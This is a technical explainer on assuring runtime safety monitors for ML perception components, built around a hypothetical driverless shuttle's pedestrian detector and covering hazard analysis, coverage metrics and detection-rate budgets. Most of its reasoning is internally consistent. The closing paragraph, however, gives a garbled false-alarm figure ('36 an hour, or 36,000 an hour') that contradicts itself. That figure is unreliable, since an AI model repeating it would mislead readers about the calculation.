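# Assuring safety monitors for machine-learning components in autonomous systems

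## What a safety monitor is and what has to be shown about it

A safety monitor is a component that runs alongside another part of a machine, looks for signs that it has gone wrong, and raises an alarm so that the machine can switch to a safe action. The idea comes from dependability engineering, the study of how systems can keep working, or fail harmlessly, when a part breaks. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) lists at least seven other names for monitors in the literature, including safety kernels, safety bags and guardian agents.

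Monitors matter more when a system relies on machine learning (ML). An ML component is a part of the system that learned its behaviour from data, such as a neural network that finds people in camera images. Developers use ML components for tasks that nobody knows how to program by hand, but the components make mistakes that are hard to predict. Before deploying such a system, a developer may have to write a safety case. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. If the argument relies on a monitor, the developer needs evidence that the monitor works.

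### A driverless shuttle

A hypothetical driverless shuttle carries passengers round a business park at 25 km/h, on a fixed route and in daylight. Engineers call such stated conditions the operational design domain (ODD). A forward-facing camera feeds a pedestrian detector, a neural network that draws a box round each person it finds in the image. The driving software stops the shuttle if there is a box in its path and otherwise drives on. The safety requirement is that, within its ODD, the shuttle must stop before it reaches a person in its path.

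The detector is the ML component. The monitor runs next to it, as *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes. It takes the same inputs as the detector and estimates the risk of acting on the detector's output. If the risk is high, it raises an alarm that triggers the fallback, which on the shuttle is emergency braking. Another vehicle might slow down or switch to a different sensor.

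In a factory, a monitor can be much simpler than this. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a mobile robot that must not collide with a human. Its monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle that a laser senses. That rule is too simple for a road, because a laser reading does not distinguish a pedestrian, for whom the vehicle must stop, from a moving car, for which it need only slow a little. Raw pixel values do not help either, because no simple rule can detect a person from them. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the monitor should watch the ML function that locates pedestrians. A slow shuttle could perhaps tolerate more unnecessary stops than a car in traffic, so a laser check remains an option for it, although the extra stops would make the shuttle less useful.

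The detector makes an error whenever its output is wrong, but most errors hurt nobody. If it misses a woman on a bench thirty metres from the road, the shuttle drives on just as it would have if the detector had found her. A dangerous error is one that could lead the system to violate a safety requirement. Missing the same woman as she steps into the braking zone (the strip of road the shuttle needs to stop, plus a margin) is a dangerous error, because the shuttle may hit her.

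Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, the field's standard vocabulary since 2004, distinguish an error inside a system from a failure that its users can observe, and note that many errors never cause a failure. For ML components, the danger from an error also depends on what the vehicle is doing. Ferreira and colleagues cite work on an obstacle detector whose errors threatened safety only at certain speeds and distances to other vehicles. Similarly, if the shuttle's detector misses a person while the shuttle is standing at a stop, the error does not endanger that person.

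Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) report in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* that the most common assumption in research on monitors for image classifiers is that every misclassification affects safety equally. They object that failing to detect a pedestrian on the sidewalk is less hazardous than other errors. This matters for a safety case because a monitor could catch 90% of errors and still miss most of the dangerous ones.

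### Why testing before release is not enough

Developers test a detector on labelled images before release, and they should. But a good result leaves a lot open.

Nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like in every posture, outfit and lighting condition. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers use ML mostly because a component can learn from examples where a full specification is not possible. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) explains that this makes assurance difficult, because established practice for critical systems is to verify that the implementation meets its specification, and a neural network has no explicit design derived from one.

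The inputs are also open-ended. McDermid and colleagues contrast road vehicles with London's Docklands Light Railway, which has run autonomously with a good safety record in an environment where physical controls keep people off the tracks. The shuttle shares its road with other people, and no test set can include everyone it might encounter. Accident statistics from road driving may not be enough either. Terrosi and colleagues note that some self-driving vehicles must match or substantially beat human accident rates, and that road testing cannot feasibly demonstrate rates so low by simple statistics.

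A network's own confidence score is not a reliable warning of errors. Ferreira and colleagues list over-confidence among the basic problems of neural networks, which can deliver wrong outputs with high scores. The score also can't reveal a pedestrian whom the shuttle's detector misses altogether, because the detector outputs no box for that pedestrian and the monitor has no score to check.

Finally, a monitor cannot check the model's outputs against the right answers during operation. In a test, a person has labelled each image, so testers can see where the detector went wrong. Dario and colleagues define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which the model is correct, and call the definition "purely theoretical" because applying it would require the true answer for every possible input. A monitor therefore has to rely on signs of error, such as an unusually dark image, odd activity inside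 the network or a disagreement with another sensor. These signs can mislead, because a network may handle an unfamiliar image well and fail on one that closely resembles its training data.

All of this applies to the monitor too. The traditional answer is to keep the monitor simple. Terrosi and colleagues describe the ideal monitor as much simpler than the controller it checks, so that verifying it gives strong confidence in its reliability. Many monitors for ML components fall short of that ideal because they learned from data what counts as normal. The developer of such a monitor has moved part of the problem from the detector to the monitor, and must still provide evidence for that part.

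### The York assurance objectives

The University of York's *Body of Knowledge*, an online collection of guidance on robotics and autonomous systems (RAS), divides assurance into objectives, three of which directly concern monitors.

*3.1.6 Identifying machine learning deviations* sets the objective to "identify potential sources of deviation from required behaviour" in the elements that use ML. Its examples are false positives and false negatives. For the shuttle, a false positive would be a box round a litter bin, and a false negative would be a missed pedestrian. According to the page, such deviations are often harder to identify than in traditional systems because ML is hard to explain.

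*3.2.1 Managing failures of machine learned elements* calls for "effective mitigations" for the sources of deviation the developer has identified. The developer must show that each source is under control, if necessary by adding requirements or changing the design, for example by including a monitor.

*2.6.1 Monitoring RAS operation* covers the period after release. Its objective is to identify changes during operation that may result in unsafe behaviour, with a focus on the assumptions behind the assurance case. For example, if a camera needs a minimum level of light and the lighting may fail, the light level must be monitored.

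These goals are sensible, but the guidance on reaching them is uneven. In the version of the page archived in August 2026, the entry for practical guidance on managing ML failures read "To be determined", as did the entry on the page about identifying ML deviations. For operation, however, the Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *2.6 Handling change during operation* marks guidance on monitoring as available.

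York also addresses the subject in its system-level method. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) issued a new version of that method in July 2026, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. McDermid and colleagues, describing the method two years earlier, said that it includes a phase for hazardous failures such as misclassified or undetected objects. But they also conceded that their approach "is not precise about the level of evidence needed for the safety case", and that level is what someone defending a monitor most needs to know.

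### Five claims

The goal for the shuttle is that the monitor and the brakes together keep the detector's errors from causing a collision. No single test could support a statement that broad. It splits into five claims, each of which needs evidence of its own:

1. The developers know which kinds of dangerous error the detector can make.
2. For each kind, some monitor is responsible.
3. The monitor flags enough of these errors, early enough for the fallback to work.
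4. After a timely alarm, the fallback makes the situation safe.
5. Claims 1 to 4 stay true while the shuttle is in service.

AMLAS (York's method for ML components) and other argument patterns lay out claims like these formally, but how the claims depend on one another matters more here. Suppose the developers never thought of people in wheelchairs. Then no monitor is responsible for catching failures to detect them, the test set probably contains none, and the measured detection rate looks excellent. The gap is in claim 1, and evidence for claim 3 will not reveal it.

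Claim 4 is easy to take for granted. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning-based robots and vehicles, notes that "detection alone cannot prevent harm". Protection has to act while intervention is still possible. An alarm raised when the pedestrian is one metre from the bumper is correct but too late to help, so claim 3 fails. If the alarm comes early enough but the tyres slide on wet leaves, claim 4 fails. The survey also warns that shared failures can compromise several safeguards at once, and recommends testing the safeguards both individually and together. On the shuttle, for example, dirt on the lens could blind both the detector and a monitor that uses the same camera.

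A monitor that raises an alarm all the time satisfies claim 3, because it catches every dangerous error, but it also keeps the shuttle from going anywhere. Evidence on detection therefore means little without the number of false alarms, which are alarms raised when the detector's output was safe to use. False alarms reduce useful operation and can also be dangerous. Terrosi and colleagues mention that hard braking, for example, can get a vehicle hit from behind.

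### Milliseconds and months

People use "monitoring" for two activities on very different timescales, and claim 5 belongs mainly to the slower one. The faster kind judges single outputs, without human help, and ends in an action such as braking. At 25 km/h, the shuttle moves about 70 centimetres before the alarm sounds if the monitor takes 100 milliseconds to judge an image.

Meanwhile, the operator can watch the whole fleet over months. Alarms might become more frequent on one stretch of the route after a school opens there. No single alarm would show a problem with the safety case, but the trend may mean that an assumption about how many children cross the road no longer holds. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating how ML components perform in different situations, calls this slower activity continuous safety assurance, which involves looking for gaps in the safety argument and updating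 it so that it stays valid throughout the system's life.

The two activities share data but serve different purposes. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* allows for both responses to the same alarm, with the system taking a safe action and engineers considering what the alarm implies for the safety case. A later fleet review can't protect a pedestrian who is in danger now, and a monitor may brake correctly every time without alerting anyone that it is braking far more often than it used to. *CUBICS* adds that runtime monitors typically output only "violated" or "not violated", whereas a safety argument about failure probabilities needs a quantified degree of confidence. Someone therefore has to turn the alarms into numbers and decide which values should trigger a review.

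### Three quantities called "coverage"

Safety cases and papers often express a monitor's worth as its coverage, a term used for at least three different quantities. The shuttle figures below are invented for a case in which the developers listed ten kinds of dangerous error and then produced 1,000 dangerous errors in simulation.

| Quantity | What it measures | Shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Failure-mode coverage | Share of the listed kinds of dangerous error for which some monitor is responsible | 9 of 10 kinds: 90% |
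| Detection rate | Share of dangerous errors that the monitor flags in time for the fallback to work | 800 of 1,000 errors: 80% |
| Intervention success rate | Share of dangerous errors that the monitor detects and the fallback makes harmless | 760 of 1,000 errors: 76% |

The 90% is the least informative of these numbers because it counts kinds of error, which differ in how often they occur. If the one kind without a monitor accounts for 40% of the dangerous errors on the road, the detection rate can hardly exceed 60%, however good the monitors for the other nine are. A kind that nobody listed does not lower the 90%. Avižienis and colleagues use "failure mode coverage" for something related but more demanding, namely whether components that fail do so in the ways the designers assumed.

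Hardware standards use "coverage" for something close to the detection rate. Schneider Electric's *diagnostic coverage*, a glossary entry that cites the functional-safety standard IEC 61508, defines diagnostic coverage (DC) as the fraction of dangerous failures that automatic tests detect. If dangerous failures occur at a rate λ, undetected ones occur at a rate of (1 − DC) × λ. This definition does not include a deadline, which the shuttle needs. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*, the road-vehicle standard counts failures "detected or controlled" by safety mechanisms. This wording does not separate detecting a failure from dealing with it.

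Terrosi and colleagues use "coverage" to mean the intervention success rate, which is the probability of detecting and mitigating a hazardous situation once it has arisen. In their driving simulations, they measured it as the number of crashes the monitor averted divided by the number the controller would have caused alone. They count two ways for the monitor to fail. Either it does not detect the obstacle, or it detects the obstacle and brakes but the car still crashes. In the shuttle's figures, 200 dangerous errors went undetected, and another 40 were detected but the fallback failed. The two kinds of failure need different remedies, because better brakes would not help when the monitor misses the error.

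Avižienis and colleagues also use "coverage" for how well test situations represent those a system will meet in operation. Guerin and colleagues note that in research on selective prediction, where a model may decline to answer, coverage means the size of the region of inputs on which the monitor raises no alarm. A monitor that never raised an alarm would then have 100% coverage.

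## Listing the erroneous outputs the monitor must catch

Developers can rely on a monitor to catch only those errors that they have described precisely enough to test. For the shuttle, they start from the hazard of hitting a pedestrian and work down to measurable detector outputs.

### From a collision to a wrong box

One way to identify erroneous outputs is to build a fault tree, which breaks a system-level failure into basic events in the components (*Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers*, 2025). The shuttle may hit someone because the brakes fail or because the driving software commands a stop too late. The software may be late because of a bug or because the detector gave it a wrong output. Only the branch with the wrong detector output concerns the ML component.

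This step is easy to get wrong. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, corrected an earlier fault tree for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. The earlier tree equated a missing warning with loss of the warning function. Pai separated the two because a warning can fail to appear while the system is running. This is usually what happens with a learned component, since nothing has broken when the network misses an object.

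A wrong output on a single image rarely causes a crash. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) therefore pairs a driving scenario with the sequence of wrong outputs that would cause a crash in it. In the paper's worked example, a car travelling at 40 km/h has to stop behind a stationary one. Physics and simulation showed that a braking gap of 0.48 seconds, or five images at ten per second, could be enough for a collision. But the car's tracking software forgets an object only after nine consecutive misses, so the detector has to miss the stationary car at least 14 times.

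Suppose the shuttle brakes at 3 m/s², takes ten images a second, and orders a stop once three images in a row show a person in its path. Confirming the person and building up brake pressure together take half a second. At 25 km/h, the shuttle covers 3.5 m in that time and another 8 m while braking. With a 2 m margin, the braking zone is 13.5 m long. The shuttle travels another 0.7 m for each image by which detection is delayed, so a delay of three images uses up the margin.

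| Wrong output | On the shuttle | When it becomes dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | No box for a person in the path | Person within 13.5 m, for three images (0.3 s) or more |
| Late | The box appears only after the person has entered the braking zone | First box three or more images after entry |
| Misplaced | The box puts the person beside the path or too far ahead | Within 13.5 m, for three images, if the error exceeds 0.5 m sideways or 2 m in distance |
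| Flickering | The box drops out of some images | Within 13.5 m, after a single dropout if it falls on the third image of the count |
| Wrong class | A person gets the label "vehicle", for which the shuttle only slows | As for a missed person |
| Phantom | A box where there is no person | Three images in a row, with another vehicle less than about 6.4 m behind |

The sideways limit assumes the software checks a corridor extending half a metre beyond each side of the shuttle. The phantom limit assumes the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². The wrong-class row applies only if the developers add a second label, because a detector whose only label is "person" can't assign the wrong label.

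A late detection can lead to a less severe collision than a missed one. If the first bounding box appears when the person is 8 m away, the shuttle still hits them, but at about 16.5 km/h instead of 25 km/h.

Flickering is the least intuitive error in the table. A box that vanishes from every third image never triggers the brakes, even though the detector finds the person in the other two. The tracker in Salay and colleagues' car, however, makes brief dropouts harmless. The danger therefore depends on the software that receives the boxes, and whoever changes that software has to redo the table.

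*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) sets limits like these for a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator. The detector must place a pedestrian within 50 cm of the true position. In 99% of five-image sequences, it must not miss the pedestrian in more than one image. Both limits apply once the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, or about 78 m away at the system's top speed of 70 km/h.

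They also treat phantom braking as a hazard in its own right, and rate it as very hard to control because the driver has no chance to counteract it. They rate a missed pedestrian as easier to control, since the driver can still brake. The shuttle has no driver, so its developers can't use that second rating. The developers also need a separate safety requirement against needless hard braking, because without one a phantom detection violates no requirement and is left off the list.

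The list needs separate entries for persistent misses and flickering. Pai's system looks at twelve images and confirms a sign if at least six show it. At Pai's limit of a 10% miss rate per image, the chance of seven or more misses is about 1 in 20,000 if the misses are independent. If a sign missed once is missed every time, the chance of failing to confirm it is 1 in 10. Salay and colleagues concede that their own calculation has the same weakness, because a detector that misses an unusual-looking car once will probably keep missing it.

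### Guide words, failure modes and control actions

Engineers have several established methods for finding erroneous outputs that their first list missed. One is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a structured team exercise from the 1960s. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes how the team applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to what the design should do. The shuttle's detector should deliver one box per person, in the right place and in time. Applying "no" to this requirement identifies a missed person, "more" identifies a phantom box, and "late" identifies a box that arrives too late.

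This works well for outputs because the detector produces only a few kinds, but it is much weaker for finding causes. Listing "no box" as an error doesn't reveal that the detector might fail on people carrying umbrellas. Salay and colleagues recommend CV-HAZOP, a variant for computer vision in which analysts model the steps from scene to interpretation and apply guide words to each. This identifies possible causes such as glare or reflections, but someone still has to test whether they make this particular network fail.

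Ul Muram, Javed and Punnekkat, in *Identifying potential deviation from required behaviour*, combined HAZOP with fault trees for driverless haulers in a quarry and wrote the results as contracts. One contract guarantees safe travel at 20 km/h if, among other things, there is "no deviation in obstacle detection devices". Another assumes that commands from the site's network take at most 50 milliseconds. A monitor can measure that delay, but it can't directly observe whether a learned detector has deviated, so for an ML component the first assumption leaves open how to detect a deviation.

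In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts go through a design part by part and work out how each part could fail and what would follow. This suits a brake valve better than a neural network, which has millions of parameters but hardly any parts with a function of their own, and which can fail while every part works as built. Ferreira and colleagues point to a version for classifiers, CFMEA, in which the failure modes are the classification errors and analysts rate each error by the control action it would cause. CFMEA helps separate dangerous errors from harmless ones, but it doesn't predict when errors will occur.

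Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the whole system. Analysts list the losses to prevent, draw the controllers and what they control, and look for unsafe control actions. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gives the four ways in which an action can be unsafe, following the method's handbook:

- The controller does not provide it.
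- The controller provides it when it leads to a hazard.
- It comes too early, too late or out of order.
- It lasts too long or stops too soon.

*STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2022) does this for a simulated emergency-braking system. One hazard is an unsafe distance to the most important object ahead, and one unsafe control action is failing to brake for it. The paper traces such actions to bad sensor data, faulty processing or faulty communication, and proposes a type of monitor for each. It also examines unsafe throttle commands from the speed controller, which a list of detector errors would not include. A correct brake command may not help if the speed controller keeps accelerating the vehicle.

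STPA can also expose dangers that the monitor itself creates. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) gives the example of an output check that suppresses correct answers. The anomaly detector in Borg and colleagues' system could do this. It is meant to prevent phantom braking by rejecting images unlike the training data, and the car does not brake when an image is rejected. If the pedestrian detector correctly finds a person in unfamiliar clothes, the anomaly detector could cancel the braking.

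*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* notes that many regard STPA as covering a superset of the causes that older methods find. That seems fair for interactions between components. For learned components, though, the analysis tends to stop at "the detector reports no person", and data and testing are needed to establish which people the detector misses and in what lighting.

### Three causes of wrong outputs

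Dario and colleagues sort the inputs that may lead to errors into three groups by how these inputs relate to the ODD and the training data.

*ODD violations* are inputs from outside the stated operating conditions. If the shuttle is still running after dusk, its images violate a daylight-only ODD. Simple rules on light, position or speed can often detect such violations, and engineers can verify those rules.

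*Out-of-distribution inputs inside the ODD* are inputs that the detector should handle but that differ from its training data. They may differ in the form of the image, such as an unusual glare, or in its content. Ferreira and colleagues mention a detector trained on summer images that encounters people in winter clothes. A monitor for these inputs compares new inputs with the training data.

*In-distribution errors* are wrong outputs on inputs that resemble the training data. For example, a detector might miss a man in an ordinary coat crossing the street in ordinary light. A monitor that checks only inputs would not catch this error, because nothing about the image is unusual. Dario and colleagues assign these errors to monitors that check the model's internal activity or its outputs.

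These groups describe risky inputs, many of which the model may handle correctly. They leave out faults that do not show in the input, such as a memory error in the computer running the network, so a safety case needs to cover those faults separately.

These categories are harder to separate in practice than their definitions suggest. Dario and colleagues place the training distribution inside the ODD, reasoning that developers should collect data to match it. In their own experiment, however, only 64% of the runway images in the training set met the ODD they had written, and they removed the rest. Adversarial images, which an attacker has altered to fool the network, are also hard to classify. Dario and colleagues count them as a source of in-distribution errors, but Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) report in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers have used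 them as examples of out-of-distribution data.

Guérin and colleagues show that the line between in-distribution and out-of-distribution images can be arbitrary. As they brightened a set of test images step by step, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. These figures don't determine at which step the images stopped being in distribution.

Perfectly separating familiar from unfamiliar images would not solve the problem either. Guérin and colleagues simulated a monitor that recognises every out-of-distribution image. Even when the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the monitor missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most cases, because the classifier also failed on familiar images. It missed more with altered or adversarial images. A safety case that covers only the first two groups therefore leaves some errors uncovered.

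### Why nobody can write down the model's scope

The line that matters for safety is the edge of the model's scope. In Guérin and colleagues' notation, where f(x) is the model's output for input x and Ω(x) is the correct answer, the scope is

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }.

An ideal monitor would accept everything inside D_f and reject everything else. But writing D_f down requires all the correct answers, and developers who had those answers could use them in place of the model.

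They can't describe the boundary of a model's scope in words either. An ODD has limits such as "daylight" or "below 25 km/h", whereas a model's scope has holes in unexpected places. One network in Guérin and colleagues' experiments misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on. The scope is also specific to one model, so retraining a detector may close some holes and open others.

Whether a detector's output counts as correct depends on the criterion chosen. Testers usually accept a box if it overlaps the true one by at least 0.5 on a standard scale from 0 to 1. Dario and colleagues required 0.7 for runways, which shrinks the scope without changing the model. For the shuttle, the limits in the first table are a better basis because they follow from how the vehicle uses the box.

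In practice, developers estimate error rates for conditions they can describe, such as children 10 to 15 m away in bright sun. These estimates are useful, but an average error rate over a group of images does not identify which of them are safe.

### Assigning monitors to errors

Once the developers have listed the errors, they can assign monitors to them. The next table shows seven of the shuttle's ten kinds of dangerous error. Some are split by cause because different causes require different monitors. The four candidate monitors are a light sensor, a check on whether the image resembles the training data, a check on whether boxes move plausibly from image to image, and a laser that scans the path at knee height.

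| Dangerous error | Light sensor | Image check | Box check | Laser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed: too little light | Yes | | | Yes |
| Missed: unusual glare | | Yes | | Yes |
| Missed: person lying on the road | | | | |
| Late: person steps out from behind a van | | | | Yes |
| Misplaced: person appears too far away | | | | Yes |
| Flickering: box drops out | | | Yes | |
| Phantom: box round a face on a poster | | | | Yes |

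A "yes" means only that the monitor is responsible for catching the error, and tests have to show how often it succeeds. The columns matter as much as the rows because they show which errors each monitor covers. The laser is the only monitor for three of these errors, so if it fails, three more errors will have no monitor.

The row for a person lying on the road is already empty. The laser beam passes over them, and the light is fine. The image check is unlikely to react because they take up only a few pixels and the rest of the image looks ordinary, and the box check has nothing to follow without a box. A safety case has to address this gap. Borg and colleagues describe a process from ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise without any malfunction, in which developers either record a risk as acceptable or change the function and update the requirements. For the shuttle,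 that gives three options.

The developers could redesign the system by adding a second laser near the ground, or by training the detector on people lying down and building a monitor for the cases it still misses. Either change needs a new analysis. For example, a low laser may stop the shuttle for fallen branches.

Borg and colleagues limited their requirement to upright pedestrians, which is reasonable for a simulator. On a real road, someone may still faint even if the ODD excludes people lying down. A restriction on use works only if it changes what can happen, for example by fencing the route or putting an attendant on board.

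The developers could justify the risk by arguing that people lie on this road so rarely that it is acceptable. They would need incident records or another basis for that estimate, and a severity rating, which here would be the highest. Someone with the authority to accept the risk would then have to do so explicitly. This option is the easiest to abuse, because a lack of records can be mistaken for evidence of safety.

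### Why practitioners find this hard

For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who work on ML for critical systems, mostly at companies in fields such as driving, telecommunications and industrial cameras. Many of the problems they describe concern the steps above.

Four interviewees said they could see the model only as a black box, and so could not work out how a fault inside it would lead to a failure. Part of the reason is commercial; one function developer explained that the network came from a supplier who did not want to share the details. Five had trouble defining the metrics a monitor should check. They had confidence scores but did not know how these related to correct behaviour. A functional safety manager said, "We say confidence, that's really important. But what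 can actually go wrong here?"

Listing the erroneous outputs a monitor must catch is the right first step, and developers can do much of it without inspecting the network's internals. The list depends on the vehicle and on how its software uses the bounding boxes. Supplier secrecy is a greater obstacle to finding the causes of errors and to building monitors that use the model's internal activity. Heyn and colleagues recommend avoiding restrictive secrecy and tying confidence scores to measured performance.

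Some interviewees objected to relying so heavily on the monitor for safety. Safety standards offer little guidance on ML, so companies often assign the safety requirements to a conventional monitor instead. One developer said safety should come from the model and the monitor together. Others worried that the monitor's computing demands could slow the system enough to violate its timing requirements.

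Ten interviews are too few to show how common these problems are, and the companies' contacts helped choose the participants. But the published research gives practitioners little help with this step. In their later survey, Ferreira and colleagues report that most researchers working on ML monitoring consider only whether the model is wrong, and they say that using a system's hazard analysis to refine the monitor's requirements is still unexplored.

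### Arguing that the list is complete enough

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that high assurance is impossible without a systematic method for finding hazards. That seems right, but no analysis can prove that a list of failure modes is complete, so the safety case must also address failures the analysis may have missed.

It helps to list wrong outputs separately from their causes. A detector returns boxes at a certain time, each with a position, a size and perhaps a label. Any wrong output must therefore be a missing box, an extra box, or a box with the wrong position, size, label or time. Developers can argue logically that this list of error types is complete. They cannot argue the same for causes, because nobody can list everything that might make a network miss a person.

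Salay and colleagues express the remaining doubt in their safety case as two separate claims. The first is that, within each listed scenario, the listed pattern of wrong outputs covers every way the detector could cause a crash. The second puts a limit on crashes outside all the listed scenarios. As possible evidence for that limit, they cite a US government catalogue of pre-crash scenarios that accounts for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, leaving 0.6%. They acknowledge that this assumes data on human drivers apply to automated ones. That is a big assumption, because a driverless vehicle may crash in ways that people rarely do.

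For the claim about patterns, they suggest simulating random drives and checking whether each crash fits the list. If 300 simulated crashes all fit, then with 95% confidence no more than about 1% of crashes in that simulator come from unlisted patterns. But a simulator can only produce what its makers put into it. The one Borg and colleagues used had eight pedestrian figures, of which only one was a child, a boy, and none used a wheelchair.

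Independent reviewers offer another check. Borg and colleagues had several people inspect their requirements separately, which led to two new requirements, that the detector must work for pedestrians of any size and of any appearance. They then estimated how much work remained using capture–recapture, a technique from wildlife counting. Suppose one analyst lists 12 failure modes for the shuttle, another lists 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15, and the analysts have found 14 between them, so about one is missing. The estimate is probably too low, because analysts with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

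Developers can also rely less on the list of causes. The laser responds to an upright person in the path whether the detector missed them because of glare, because of an odd costume or for no apparent reason. It therefore covers many causes that nobody has thought of, as long as they do not also affect the laser. Developers can rely on this check more safely than on a long list of causes, but they must include its physical limits, such as the height of the beam, in the safety case.

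## Setting the detection rate, reaction time and false-alarm limit

Once developers have listed the dangerous errors, they need to decide how many the monitor may miss, how quickly it must react and how many false alarms it may raise. They should derive all three limits from the accident rate claimed in the safety case.

### From an accident rate to a detection rate

Four estimates give the accident rate:

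accident rate = rate of dangerous errors × chance that an unhandled error causes harm × (1 − detection rate × fallback success)

Fallback success is the share of timely alarms after which the fallback prevents harm. The bracketed term is therefore the share of dangerous errors that go unhandled because the monitor misses them or the fallback fails.

Suppose the shuttle's detector makes one dangerous error per 10,000 km. An unhandled error leads to contact with a person only 10% of the time, because people often move out of the way. Without a monitor, the shuttle would make contact with someone about once every 100,000 km. The target is one contact per 10 million km, so the monitor and brakes together must handle 99% of dangerous errors. If emergency braking works after 99.5% of timely alarms, the detection rate has to be 0.99 / 0.995, or about 99.5%.

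Lowering the detection rate from 99.5% to 97% raises the share of dangerous errors left unhandled from 1% to about 3.5%, and the accident rate to 3.5 times the target. Demonstrating a 99.5% detection rate with 95% confidence is hard because it takes about 600 dangerous errors with no misses.

The fallback limits what any monitor can achieve. If braking works after fewer than 99% of timely alarms, even a perfect monitor can't meet the shuttle's target. *Dual Stress* (2026), which tests a monitor for a vehicle's navigation controller, reports that braking on the alarm avoided the collision in 82 of 85 cases (96.5%, with an uncertainty range of 90.1% to 98.8%). Those cases differ from the shuttle's, so the figure doesn't directly apply, but it suggests 99.5% is an ambitious assumption.

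The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 contains a similar calculation in an annex. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, give it as

A_H = R_HB × P(E|HB) × P(C|E) × P(S|C).

A_H is the acceptable rate of harm and R_HB is the rate of hazardous behaviour. The three probabilities are that the behaviour occurs in a situation where it can do harm, that people fail to control that situation, and that the outcome is severe. Developers solve the equation for R_HB to find how much hazardous behaviour they can tolerate. Putze and colleagues find several flaws in this calculation, most of which also apply to the shuttle's formula.

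### Assumptions behind the four factors

**Rate of dangerous errors.** In the rate of one error per 10,000 km, each episode counts once, so missing the same person for five seconds is one error. Using this rate in service means assuming that the shuttle meets people as often as it did when the developers measured the rate. Putze and colleagues warn that this exposure depends on the system's own decisions, such as its choice of route. If the operator reroutes the shuttle past a canteen, the error rate may rise even though the detector is the same.

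**Chance of harm.** The 10% has to hold for the errors that remain unhandled, which may be more likely than average to cause harm. For example, a monitor might do badly on people who step out at close range, who also have the least time to jump aside. If 30% of unhandled errors lead to contact instead of 10%, the accident rate triples. Putze and colleagues make the same objection to the ISO equation, arguing that each probability should depend on all the earlier steps, not only the one just before it.

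**Detection rate.** The test must contain each type of error in the same proportion as on the road. Terrosi and colleagues found that retraining the detector can change which errors are left for the monitor to catch, so the rate applies to only one version of the detector.

**Fallback success** has to be measured in the conditions that produce alarms. Braking tests on dry tarmac are of little use if most of the detector's errors happen in heavy rain.

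The formula also treats all dangerous errors as one kind. Putze and colleagues point out that several hazardous behaviours can lead to the same harm, so developers have to add up the risk from each. For the shuttle, they would calculate an accident rate for each of the ten listed kinds of error and compare the sum with the target.

### The time budget

An alarm counts towards the detection rate only if it leaves enough room to stop. Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026), in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, calculate the distance their laser-based braking monitor has to watch as

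distance = v × τ + v² / (2a) + buffer,

where v is the speed, τ the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. For the shuttle, these terms are the 3.5 m covered in half a second, the 8 m of braking and the 2 m margin that make up its 13.5 m braking zone.

The half second might consist of 0.1 s to capture and judge one image, 0.2 s for two more images that confirm the alarm, and 0.2 s for the brakes to respond. To reduce false alarms, an engineer may propose waiting for another two images. At ten images a second, that adds 0.2 s, during which the shuttle travels 1.4 m. That leaves only 0.6 m of the margin to cover a worn brake pad or an error in the measured distance.

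The budget also assumes that the monitor checks the same images as the detector, at the same time. If the monitor starts only after the detector has missed a person in three images, the delay uses up the whole margin.

Driving more slowly shortens the stopping distance more than faster software does. Borg and colleagues settled on ten images a second for their emergency-braking system because further improvements in reaction time would barely shorten the stopping distance. Slowing to 20 km/h cuts the distance the shuttle needs to react and stop from 11.5 m to 7.9 m, a larger reduction than it would get from eliminating the half-second delay.

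A detection rate needs a deadline, as a simulation study by Pan and colleagues shows. They put a cylinder at the outer edge of the vehicle's path, on straight roads and on curves, and compared ways of defining the area the monitor watches. With a simple parallelogram, the monitor detected the cylinder in every trial, but 36.1% of trials ended in a collision. On tight turns, the cylinder entered the watched area when the vehicle was already too close to stop. With an area that followed the sweep of the vehicle's body, the monitor also detected the cylinder in every trial, and there were no collisions.

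### How needless braking causes harm

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per image produces 36 false alarms an hour when the monitor checks ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour. If each alarm stops the shuttle, it brakes about every 700 m.

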